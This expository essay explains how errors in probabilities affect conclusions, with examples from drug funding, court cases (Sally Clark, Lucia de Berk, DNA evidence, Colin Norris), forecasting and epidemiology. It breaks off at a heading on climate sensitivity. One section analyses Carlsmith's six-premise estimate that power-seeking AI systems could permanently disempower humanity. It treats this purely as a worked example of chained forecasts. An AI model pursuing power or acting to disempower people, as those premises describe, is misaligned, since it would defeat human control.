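Suppose two drugs each cost £4,000 more per patient than existing care, with a standard deviation of £500, and the health system will pay £20,000 for a quality-adjusted life year. The expected gain is 0.50 years for drug A and 0.22 for drug B, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the results are:

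| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected net benefit per patient | £6,000 | £400 |
| Probability that the drug is cost-effective | 99.8% | 58% |
| Expected loss per patient because the correct values are unknown | About £1 | About £640 |

The conclusion that drug A is worth paying for holds in almost every run, but the same conclusion about drug B reverses in 42% of them. Paying for both is still the better choice on current evidence, because both have a positive expected net benefit. The last row shows the average loss from paying for each drug, counting the loss as zero in runs where paying is right. This average is also the most that perfect information would be worth per patient. For drug B it is £640, which is modest compared with the cost of treating one patient, but for 10,000 patients it comes to £6.4 million, which could justify another trial.

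The analysis includes only the uncertainty that the analysts put into it. Suppose every run assumes that drug A's effect lasts ten years, although the trial lasted only two. If there is a 20% chance that the effect ends with the trial, in which case the expected gain is only 0.15 years, the probability that the drug is cost-effective falls from 99.8% to about 86%. The expected net benefit falls to £4,600, so the health system should still pay for the drug.

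## Statistical and combined evidence in court

Criminal courts also compare a probability with a threshold, though they seldom state either as a number. When an expert witness gives a number, the verdict can depend on assumptions that nobody in the courtroom has tested.

### Sally Clark

Sally Clark was an English solicitor whose two baby sons died suddenly, Christopher in 1996 and Harry about a year later. In 1999 a jury convicted her of murdering both. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had told the jury that the chance of a cot death (a sudden infant death that remains unexplained after investigation) in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get about 1 in 73 million for two cot deaths.

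Squaring is valid only if cot deaths in the same family are independent. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called Meadow's testimony a serious statistical error, but researchers disagree about how large the error was. Sesardic (2007), in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*, cites several experts who considered such deaths independent. He also cites studies in which one cot death made another between 1.9 and 6 times as likely. He thinks a factor above 4 is very unlikely, and a factor of 4 makes the chance of two deaths 1 in 18 million. Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, reports an estimate by the mathematician Ray Hill that the factor is between 10 and 22. Joyce multiplies a chance of 1 in 1,303 for the first death by 1 in 100 for the second to get about 1 in 130,000 for both.

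Joyce's figure is 560 times Meadow's, but dependence accounts for a factor of only 13. The remaining factor of 43 arises because Joyce used the rate for all families, while Meadow used the rate for families with a wage earner, no smokers and a mother over 26.

Asking the right question mattered more than either correction to the figure. The prosecutor's fallacy here is to confuse the chance that a family will suffer two cot deaths with the chance that a mother whose two babies have died is innocent. Both deaths had already happened, so the jury needed to compare two rare explanations, double cot death and double murder. An appeal court held in 2000 that the precise figures were unimportant, because two cot deaths in a family were very unusual by any of them. That conclusion was robust to errors in the figures, but double murders are also very unusual. The court accepted that the figure could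 not help decide whether the deaths were natural, but upheld the convictions because it considered the other evidence overwhelming.

Joyce takes the yearly number of babies killed by their mothers, guesses that double murders are ten times rarer, and estimates the chance of a double murder at about 1 in 217,000. She rounds the chance of two cot deaths up to 1 in 100,000, which makes the probability of natural deaths just over two thirds. Without the rounding, it is 63%. Her figures imply about five double cot deaths a year in England and Wales, but a charity she cites hears of only one or two. If the charity hears of them all, a double murder is 1.5 to 3 times as probable as two cot deaths.

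### A network for the two deaths

This comparison amounts to a small Bayesian network. The cause of the first death affects the probable cause of the second, and both causes affect the medical findings. With S for a cot death, M for a murder and E for the medical evidence, the odds of two cot deaths against two murders are

P(S)/P(M) × P(second S | first S)/P(second M | first M) × P(E | two S)/P(E | two M)

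Sesardic estimates the first two ratios. He argues that some recorded cot deaths are undetected murders. If 10% are, a single cot death is 5.6 times as probable as a single murder. He treats cot deaths as independent, and assumes that a mother who has killed one baby undetected has a 10% chance of killing the next. On these assumptions, double murder is about 25 times as probable as two cot deaths before considering any medical evidence. The table shows the results for other inputs.

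| Change to Sesardic's inputs | Odds before the medical evidence |
|---|---|
| None | 26 to 1 for murder (25 with his rounding) |
| 20% of recorded cot deaths are murders | 53 to 1 for murder |
| No recorded cot deaths are murders | 8 to 1 for murder |
| One cot death makes another four times as likely | 6.5 to 1 for murder |
| The chance of a second murder is 0.78%, as Hill estimated | 2 to 1 for murder |
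| The chance of a second cot death is 1 in 100, as Joyce assumed | 1.8 to 1 for murder |
| Hill's figure, Joyce's figure and no hidden murders | 21 to 1 for cot death |

The two chances of a repeat affect the result most and are also the hardest to measure. Nobody can count how often mothers kill again after an undetected murder. The odds in the table vary by a factor of more than 1,000.

The verdict therefore depended on the medical evidence. If being sure means odds of 99 to 1, that evidence had to favour murder by a factor of about 4 starting from Sesardic's odds, but by about 2,000 starting from 21 to 1 for cot death. According to the judgment from Clark's second appeal in 2003, published by the National Archives, the pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results showing bacteria in Harry's spinal fluid, and a new expert concluded that Harry had probably died of an infection. The network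 above omits this explanation, since an infection is neither a cot death nor a murder.

The court quashed both convictions. It reasoned that the evidence about Christopher was not enough for a murder verdict by itself, so that conviction could not stand without the one for Harry's death. It added that the statistics would probably have been a separate reason to allow the appeal.

### Lucia de Berk

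In 2004, a Dutch appeal court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of seven murders and three attempted murders. H. Elffers, a law psychologist, had calculated a probability of 1 in 342 million that a nurse would by chance be on duty for as many deaths and resuscitations as she was. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) recalculated this probability from the same data in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*. Three wards had recorded 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts, and 14 of those incidents occurred during de Berk's 201 shifts.

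Elffers calculated a probability for each ward and multiplied the three together. With this method, every extra ward counts against a nurse. An innocent nurse with an unremarkable probability of 0.5 on each of ten wards would end up with about 1 in 1,000. Combining the three wards before calculating the probability gives 1 in 3.8 million.

Elffers had also assumed that every nurse has the same chance of an incident on each shift. Gill and colleagues point out that nurses differ in how readily they call a doctor, which is how an event becomes an incident. They let the rate vary between nurses according to an exponential distribution. If a nurse with average risk would expect m incidents, the probability that a randomly chosen nurse has at least k is

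(m / (1 + m))^k

Here m is 201 × 27/1,734, or 3.13, and k is 14, so the probability is 0.0206, or 1 in 49.

An exponential distribution implies large differences between nurses. In two thirds of randomly chosen pairs, one has at least twice the other's rate. Gill and colleagues call this variation modest, which is debatable, but even much smaller differences raise the probability enormously. The third and fourth rows below use their approach with less variation. The last column assumes that one nurse in 100,000 is a killer and, in the prosecution's favour, that a killer would certainly have had this many incidents.

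| Assumption | Probability of so many incidents by chance | Probability that the nurse is a killer |
|---|---|---|
| Three wards multiplied together | 1 in 342 million | 99.97% |
| Wards combined, total fixed at 27 incidents | 1 in 3.8 million | 97% |
| Same rate for all nurses, total not fixed | 1 in 180,000 | 65% |
| Rates vary, with a standard deviation of half the average | 1 in 720 | 0.7% |
| Rates vary exponentially | 1 in 49 | 0.05% |

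*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) puts the chance as high as 1 in 25. *On the (ab)use of statistics* sets out further approaches and concludes that the question of how a court should use statistics in such a case has no well-defined answer. The result depends so much on the choice of model that a single figure is misleading.

The figure was also sensitive to errors in the data. On the children's ward, all eight incidents fell in de Berk's shifts, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 9 million under Elffers's assumptions. Gill and colleagues calculated how this probability would change if staff had forgotten incidents in the other 887 shifts. One forgotten incident raises it to 1 in 1.1 million, four raise it to 1 in 30,000, and eight raise it to 1 in 1,900.

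Such mistakes were likely, and probably all went in the same direction. The investigators had no formal definition of an incident and relied partly on the memories of staff who knew what the investigators were looking for. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious explicitly because de Berk had been present. Her presence therefore helped create the coincidence that the statistics measured.

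The appeal court stated that statistical calculation played no part in its verdict. But Gill and colleagues report that the court required convincing proof of only one or two murders, and accepted the others because it seemed very improbable that so many incidents would occur during one nurse's shifts. De Berk was acquitted at a retrial in 2010.

### DNA matches

A DNA match can remain decisive even if the stated probability of a coincidental match is far too low. If a trace comes from one person and yields a full profile, the chance that an unrelated person would match is often below 1 in a billion. Suppose other evidence gives a suspect a 1% probability of having left the trace. With a coincidental match probability of 1 in a billion, a match raises the odds that the suspect left the trace to about 10 million to 1. If that probability is instead 1 in a million, the odds are still about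 10,000 to 1.

At that point, other errors matter more. A laboratory can mix up or contaminate samples and report a match for someone who did not leave the trace. If r is the chance of a coincidental match and e is the chance of such a false report, the likelihood ratio of a reported match is

1 / (r + e(1 − r))

provided that the laboratory never misses a true match.

| Coincidental match (r) | False report (e) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the suspect left the trace |
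|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0 | 1 billion | 99.99999% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99.0% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 9,900 | 99.0% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 91% |

When the chance of laboratory error (e) is realistic, a 1,000-fold error in the random match probability (r) hardly changes the result, but a tenfold error in e changes it a lot. Testing a fresh sample at a second laboratory can guard against a mix-up, but not against contamination at the scene.

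A DNA match is also weaker evidence when a relative of the suspect could have left the trace. At each marker compared, a full brother has a one in four chance of inheriting the same pair of variants as the suspect, and he may also match by coincidence. If a brother would match with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and is as likely as the suspect to have left the trace, the match makes the odds 100,000 to 1 that the suspect left it rather than the brother. That is still strong evidence, but 10,000 times weaker than the figure for a stranger. An ordinary DNA profile cannot distinguish identical twins.

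Even a certain DNA match identifies only who left the trace. Suppose a culprit would leave DNA on the victim's coat half the time. If the suspect lived with the victim and would innocently leave DNA there just as often, finding it is no evidence of guilt. If they had only shared a taxi, and innocent transfer happens once in 50 such journeys, the likelihood ratio for guilt is 25. The billion-to-one figure for the match does not affect this ratio.

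Bayesian networks can model these steps separately. *Forensic Science and How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) describes one with separate modules for a witness, glass fragments and DNA, each of which depends on whether the suspect is the right person. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) models a murder case in which the defendant said that the killer was Samoan, and DNA analysis strongly supported a Samoan source for a trace of unknown origin. How much that result helps the defence depends on whether the killer left the trace and on how often a false story would name the right ancestry by luck.

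### Linked verdicts in the Colin Norris case

When no single piece of evidence is decisive, the verdict can depend on how the pieces support each other. In 2008 an English jury convicted the nurse Colin Norris, now known as Colin Campbell, of murdering four elderly patients in Leeds and attempting to murder a fifth. The prosecution argued that he had given them insulin or a similar drug, which caused severely low blood sugar. The Court of Appeal dismissed his latest appeal in June 2025.

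The judgment in *Colin Campbell v R* (Macur, Irwin and Picken, 2025) cites an earlier ruling that neither side could use statistics about how rare such episodes are as a "diagnostic tool". In 2009 the court had gone further, holding that even if five natural cases in such a short time would be extraordinary, this did not make it more likely that all five were unnatural. That is wrong as a statement about probability. If such a cluster is more likely with a poisoner than from natural causes, it is evidence of poisoning. But both probabilities are very hard to estimate, as de Berk's case illustrates, and excluding them protects the verdict from errors in the estimates.

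The court relied instead on how the patients responded to treatment. One of them, Doris Ludlam, received 372.5 grams of glucose, although a prosecution expert testified that 5 grams an hour would keep even a very ill patient's blood sugar normal. Defence experts argued that a combination of age, frailty and illness could explain the episodes. The judges considered that theory inconsistent with the patients' records.

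The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, had argued that Norris's conviction for murdering Ethel Hall needed support from the other four cases. Macur and colleagues disagreed. Hall's was the only case where blood tests had established insulin poisoning, and the jury had separate evidence against Norris, including insulin missing from the ward and testimony that he had predicted when she would collapse. The jury could also treat her poisoning as evidence in the other cases.

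Under the court's reasoning, the Hall verdict would survive an error about one of the other patients, but an error about Hall would weaken all five verdicts. In October 2026, The Justice Gap's *‘Kafkaesque’* reported on a BBC podcast series arguing that Hall's death could have resulted from an innocent medical mix-up. If that is right, it undermines the subclaim that most supports the others.

### The conjunction problem

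Many legal claims consist of several elements that must all hold. Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused harm, and that the harm led to a loss. Civil courts generally ask whether each element is more likely than not, so a claimant can meet that standard on every element even though the claim as a whole is probably false. If the three elements are independent and each has a probability of 0.7, the probability that all of them hold is only 0.34. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, by Schwartz and Sober, uses a probability of 0.6 for each element, which gives 0.216.

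Applying the 0.5 threshold to the whole claim would avoid this but make many verdicts more fragile. If a claim has three independent elements at 0.80 each, its probability is 0.51 and it succeeds, but at 0.79 each, its probability falls to 0.49 and it fails. If the court judges each element separately, every element at 0.80 is 0.30 above the threshold.

One reply is that elements are seldom independent, since the same honest witness may support all three. If each of the three has a probability of 0.7, the probability of the whole claim can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on how the elements are related. The separate probabilities therefore do not settle whether the claim is more likely than not. *Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) proposes replacing ordinary probability with a logic in which statements can be partly true. In the usual version of that logic, a combined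 claim is as strong as its weakest element. This is the highest value ordinary probability allows, and it is too high as a probability whenever another element could be false while the weakest is true.

Another reply is that courts compare whole accounts of what happened. With three independent elements at 0.7, the claimant's account has a probability of 0.34. The most probable rival account, in which only one particular element is false, has a probability of 0.15, so the claimant wins. When the elements are independent, the claimant's account beats every rival exactly when each element is above 0.5, so this method gives the same verdicts as judging the elements separately and has the same weakness. If the defendant may combine all the rival accounts into one, their total probability is 0.66 and the defendant wins. The verdict then depends on how the court groups the rival accounts.

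### Standards of proof

Criminal courts demand much stronger proof than civil courts, and the formula for the treatment threshold explains why. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. English judges tell juries that they must be sure of guilt, without giving a number. The judge at Norris's trial added that jurors can be sure without scientific certainty, and can be sure even if another explanation is possible.

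A high threshold for conviction reduces the harm from errors, but an error can still change the verdict in a case close to the threshold. Suppose the evidence overstates the odds of guilt by a factor of 3 in a case that only just meets the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the correct probability is 25%. With a threshold of 95%, it is 86%. Both convictions are wrong by the court's standard, but the second defendant is still probably guilty. If the stated probability is 99.9%, correcting the same error lowers it only to 99.7%, and a conviction remains justified under either threshold.

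A very high threshold does not protect against a badly wrong model. The 1 in 342 million figure implied a 99.97% probability that de Berk was a killer, which would satisfy almost any standard, but allowing for moderate differences between nurses reduces that probability to less than 1%. A high threshold also requires all the innocent explanations together to be improbable. If the threshold is 95%, a single overlooked innocent explanation with a probability of 6% puts the probability of guilt below the threshold, which makes a conviction wrong.

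Courts are also reluctant to convict on statistics alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes philosophers' examples in which statistics make guilt highly probable but a conviction still seems unjustified. The judge at Clark's trial told the jury that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics". But the jurors had heard the 1 in 73 million figure, and the judges who quashed her convictions suspected that it had a major effect on the jurors.

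## Forecasts built from chains of conditions

Many forecasts have the same form as a negligence claim, because the event happens only if several conditions all hold. Forecasters often estimate the conditions one at a time and multiply the results. The product is valid even if the conditions are related, provided that each probability assumes the earlier conditions have held:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

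Errors in the factors multiply, as they do with likelihood ratios. If six factors are each 25% too high, the forecast is almost four times what it should be.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used such a chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the risk that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The estimate is a well-documented example of the method, but its numbers reflect his views in April 2021 and are not a current forecast. Each premise in the table assumes that the ones above it are true.

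| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Total if this premise is 0.1 lower or higher |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 0.65 | 4.3% or 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 4.5% or 5.8% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 3.9% or 6.4% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 4.3% or 5.9% |
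| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 0.40 | 3.9% or 6.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 4.6% or 5.4% (at most 1) |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives 5.1%. An error of 0.1 in one probability changes the product only moderately, but if all six are 0.1 too high, the correct product is 1.6%, and if all six are 0.1 too low, it is 12.7%. If each probability is independently as likely to be 0.1 too high as 0.1 too low, the correct product has a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points.

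Carlsmith's low and high estimates for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Small changes are enough to double the original total, such as raising the two premises at 0.65 to 0.74, the one at 0.80 to 0.91, and the two at 0.40 to 0.46.

Open Philanthropy also invited outside reviews. Twelve reviewers gave totals ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. A group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, put the total at 1%.

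Some of this spread comes from moderate disagreements in the same direction. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated 30% and the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel 0.4%, a 74-fold difference. They never differed by more than a factor of five on a single premise, but Lifland gave the higher probability on all six. The lowest total, from the philosopher David Thorstad, depends mainly on two extreme inputs, a probability of 0.001 for the third premise and 0.005 for the fifth.

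### The multiple-stage fallacy

Two of the reviewers worried that splitting the risk into stages had made it look too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a tiny number.

Yudkowsky's main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. By the time Trump had passed four of them, prediction markets put his chance of passing the remaining two at 74%, whereas Silver's numbers implied 25%. One surprising outcome does not prove that 2% was unreasonable. Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate might have been defensible, but he objects to how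 Silver reached it.

A chain can give too low a total if the forecaster doesn't condition each stage on the earlier ones. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong. Strong candidates pass each of six stages with probability 0.90, and others pass each with probability 0.45. The overall probability of passing any one stage is then 0.495, and multiplying six of these gives 1.5%. The correct total is 6.1%, because a candidate who passes the early stages is probably strong. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 59%.

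Yudkowsky argues that even people who know this rule follow it too weakly, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one. Carlsmith acknowledges the same danger. For his fifth premise, he has to consider what would happen after AI systems had already caused $1 trillion of damage. Precautions would already have failed badly by then, and it was hard to imagine in 2021 how much that should raise the probability of further failure.

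The product is also too low if the outcome can happen in ways the chain leaves out. Carlsmith describes his product as a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two for other routes. Adding two points to 5% raises the estimate by 40%, so missing routes matter most when the product is small. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put the overall risk at 65%, although his probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%.

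Forecasters can set the probability of each stage too close to 0.5. If six stages each have a true probability of 0.95, the event has a probability of 0.74. A cautious forecaster who gives each stage 0.85 gets 0.38. Yudkowsky points out that the markets' figure of 74% required probabilities of around 0.90 and 0.80 for Trump's last two stages, which would have sounded overconfident to many people.

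This bias lowers the probability of whichever outcome the forecaster splits into stages. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low. He also thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, should be the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival requires five successes and a forecaster gives each a probability of 0.80, the risk of catastrophe is 67%. Carlsmith restated his argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and still got about 5%, but he had chosen the new probabilities to be consistent with the original ones.

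Other people defend the use of stages. Yudkowsky's harshest example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones, and that no alternative route was nearly as likely as the main one. He wanted to see more cases before calling the method a fallacy. In the same discussion, a commenter quoted a participant in a large forecasting tournament who recalled that the best forecasters used the method all the time, though this recollection doesn't show whether the method made them more accurate.

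Carlsmith replies in *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things it requires. There is psychological evidence for this concern. Farnam Street quotes a 1974 account by Daniel Kahneman of studies in which people overestimated the probability that several events would all happen, because they started from the probability of a single event and did not lower it enough. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages corrects that mistake, but can produce an underestimate if those probabilities are too low.

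Using fewer premises does not make the total much less sensitive to small errors. Carlsmith's three-premise version has probabilities of 0.65, 0.35 and 0.20, which multiply to 4.6%. Lowering all three by 0.1 gives 1.4%, and raising them by 0.1 gives 10.1%. That range is almost as wide in proportion as the range for six premises.

### What rounding does to forecasts

How precise forecasters' probabilities can be is partly an empirical question. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) studied 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 geopolitical questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

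Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into equal bins and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The table shows how much the rounding worsened the average score.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
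|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The best forecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding, partly because their errors were so small to begin with. Rounding to two bins turns a correct forecast of 0.99 into 0.75, which raises its squared error from 0.0001 to 0.0625. A few such questions can dominate an average of percentage losses. With two bins, the superforecasters' median loss was 142%, much lower than their average. Even so, their small distinctions carried information, and the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

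These losses measure how much rounding worsens scores, not whether it changes decisions. Rounding to two bins turns every forecast above 0.50 into 0.75 and every forecast below 0.50 into 0.25. Someone who acts whenever an event is more likely than not would therefore make the same decisions after rounding, even though the average score gets 31% worse. But if they acted only on forecasts above 0.90, rounding 0.95 to 0.75 would reverse the decision.

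Rounding distorts a forecast more when it affects every probability in a chain. Rounding each of Carlsmith's probabilities to the midpoint of its bin would have lowered his total from 5.1% to 3.8% with seven bins and to 2.0% with two. His premises also concerned events decades away, whereas the tournament forecasts were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, so the ability to distinguish 11 levels of probability in the tournament does not show that anyone can do so for events in 2070.

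### Whether subquestions improve forecasts

Splitting a question into subquestions can help even if the answers aren't multiplied together. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 forecasting questions. GPT-5 researched and answered the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the answers to make the final forecast. With the subquestions, Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the data.

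That is fairly good evidence of an improvement, but it does not show that splitting the question caused it. The agent also did more research for the subquestions, two days after the original research. More research on the undivided question might have helped just as much.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tests a decomposition that resembles Bayesian updating more than a chain of conditions. An AI agent starts with a base probability and adjusts it for each relevant factor. Its forecasts were more accurate than those of strong AI agents without this structure, and more accurate than market-implied probabilities. Because the agent records each adjustment, a reader can check which one moved the forecast most.

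Breaking a forecast into subquestions helps less if the ones that matter are left out. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, define a crux as a subquestion on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. They asked language models to name the cruxes in advance for 59 basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then compared pairs of finished forecasts to find the actual disagreements.

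The two lists overlapped less than they would have if someone had pooled all the cruxes and divided them at random. The models mostly failed to foresee what their forecasts would depend on, though this doesn't mean they did worse than guessing, since random division would make even two very different lists overlap. For example, one model expected free throws to decide a basketball game, but its forecasts disagreed about how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game. Five forecasts of a game revealed on average only 61% of the cruxes that nine revealed, so a chain based on a single attempt is likely to miss some.

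### Consistency tests

If a forecaster's direct answer differs from the answer implied by their own subclaims, at least one is wrong. Suppose a machine has one of three faults, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chances of a breakdown with each fault are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. The overall probability of a breakdown is 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.02, or 0.54. A forecaster who gives these numbers but directly estimates 0.65 is inconsistent.

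In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven language models tests of this kind, asking for each probability in a separate conversation. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of their decompositions. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had a gap of 0.37 in log-odds, or about 9 percentage points for probabilities near one half.

When a model's direct answer and its decomposition differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds, the direct answer's error was on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the two nearly agreed. But a large gap did not show which answer was more accurate, and splitting a question did not improve every model's forecasts. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was inconsistent, its decomposition was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer was more accurate on average. When several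 claims all had to be true, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its decompositions, as in the studies Kahneman described, but Gemini's tended to be lower.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured a model's inconsistency as the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading at its stated probabilities. In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.40 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges of a share's return, but 0.8167 to the combined range. The two parts add up to 0.7833, so a bettor who buys both and sells the combination gains 0.0334 whatever happens.

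Across 15 models, the guaranteed profit varied about 100-fold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More consistent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Inconsistency rose when the questions had more logical links between them, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. But a perfectly consistent forecaster can still be inaccurate, such as one who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

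Adjusting probabilities only to make them consistent improves forecasts less than rethinking them. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) generated related questions for each forecast and trained a model to revise the answers together, using the reasoning behind each one. The revisions improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecaster by 9.3% and reduced its inconsistencies by 82–90%. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set removed every inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. Averaging ten separate forecasts of the same question improved it by 6.6%, so some of the benefit of related questions may come from having more attempts.

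### Which forecasts survive errors

A base rate near 0% or 100% helps protect a forecast from errors in the evidence about a particular case. Bosse and colleagues noticed that plans announced by large institutions almost never happen within three months. Suppose that 5% of them do. If encouraging news has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a forecaster treats it as 4, the forecast is 17% when it should be 10%, but either way the plan probably won't happen in time.

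Errors in the probabilities also matter less when a forecast covers a short period. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, it has a 3% chance of happening within three months and a 45% chance within five years. If the monthly chance is actually 2%, these rise to 6% and 70%. The event is still unlikely within three months, but it is now more likely than not within five years. Longer forecasts also leave more time for events that nobody included in the calculation.

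A forecast built from a chain of conditions is fragile when it combines many uncertain conditions and there is no record of similar cases to check the result against. The Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations, has the same problem. A chain of near-certain conditions is much less fragile. If six conditions each have a 1% chance of failing, the chance that the event will not happen is at most 6% (the union bound), and doubling every chance of failure raises that limit only to 12%.

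A conclusion with a wide margin can hold even when the probabilities in the chain are uncertain. Carlsmith's highest inputs gave about 40%, so all his estimates made such a catastrophe less likely than not. But few people would wait for a 50% risk of catastrophe before acting. A government with a threshold of 1% would still act if all six premises' probabilities were 0.1 lower, but one with a threshold of 5% would change its decision if any one of them were 0.03 lower.

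## Conclusions in the empirical sciences

A scientist who doubts one input to a conclusion can often collect a different kind of evidence, which few forecasters of distant events can do. Some scientific conclusions now have so much support that moderate errors in the probabilities behind them would not overturn them, while others still depend on one or two inputs that nobody can measure well.

### Smoking and lung cancer

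By the 1950s, researchers had found that smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Statisticians call such a hidden common cause a confounder. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted 2009), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues responded by calculating how strong the confounder would have to be to explain the difference.

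Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry it, the ratio of their cancer rates is

(1 + (k − 1)p₁) / (1 + (k − 1)p₀)

This ratio is always less than p₁/p₀, however large k is. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene must therefore be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 5% of non-smokers and 90% of smokers carried it, it would have to multiply the risk of cancer by about 19. If more than one non-smoker in nine carried it, it could not explain a ninefold risk. Zwahlen notes in a commentary that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be more than 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers.

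VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this reasoning into a general measure. If a confounder multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most a, and is at most b times as common in one group as in the other, it can change the observed risk ratio by at most a factor of

ab / (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the size that a and b must both reach to explain the whole association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), and for a ratio below 1, 1/RR replaces RR in the formula. The table gives the E-value for four associations and for the end of each confidence interval nearest to no effect. The smoking figures are from *Examples from Sensitivity Analysis without Assumptions* and the rest are from VanderWeele and Ding.

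| Association | Risk ratio | E-value | E-value at the end of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 10.73 | 20.9 | 15.5 |
| Formula feeding and infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding and the mother's risk of ovarian cancer | 0.5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

A confounder that tripled the risk of lung cancer and was three times as common among smokers would reduce the ratio only from 10.73 to about 6. The same confounder could fully explain the leukaemia result. Yet the leukaemia result is more statistically significant than the ovarian cancer result (p below 0.001, compared with 0.006). A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a confounder could still account for the result.

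An E-value's meaning depends on what the researchers have already adjusted for. A value of 2.5 is more reassuring in a study that adjusted for income, education and occupation than in one that adjusted only for education, because an unmeasured confounder has to act beyond those adjustments. The E-value also does not account for measurement error or biased selection of participants. Cornfield and colleagues addressed selection separately. If smoking did not affect death rates and the studies had started with unusual groups of people, the difference between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk over time, but it grew.

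### Climate sensitivity

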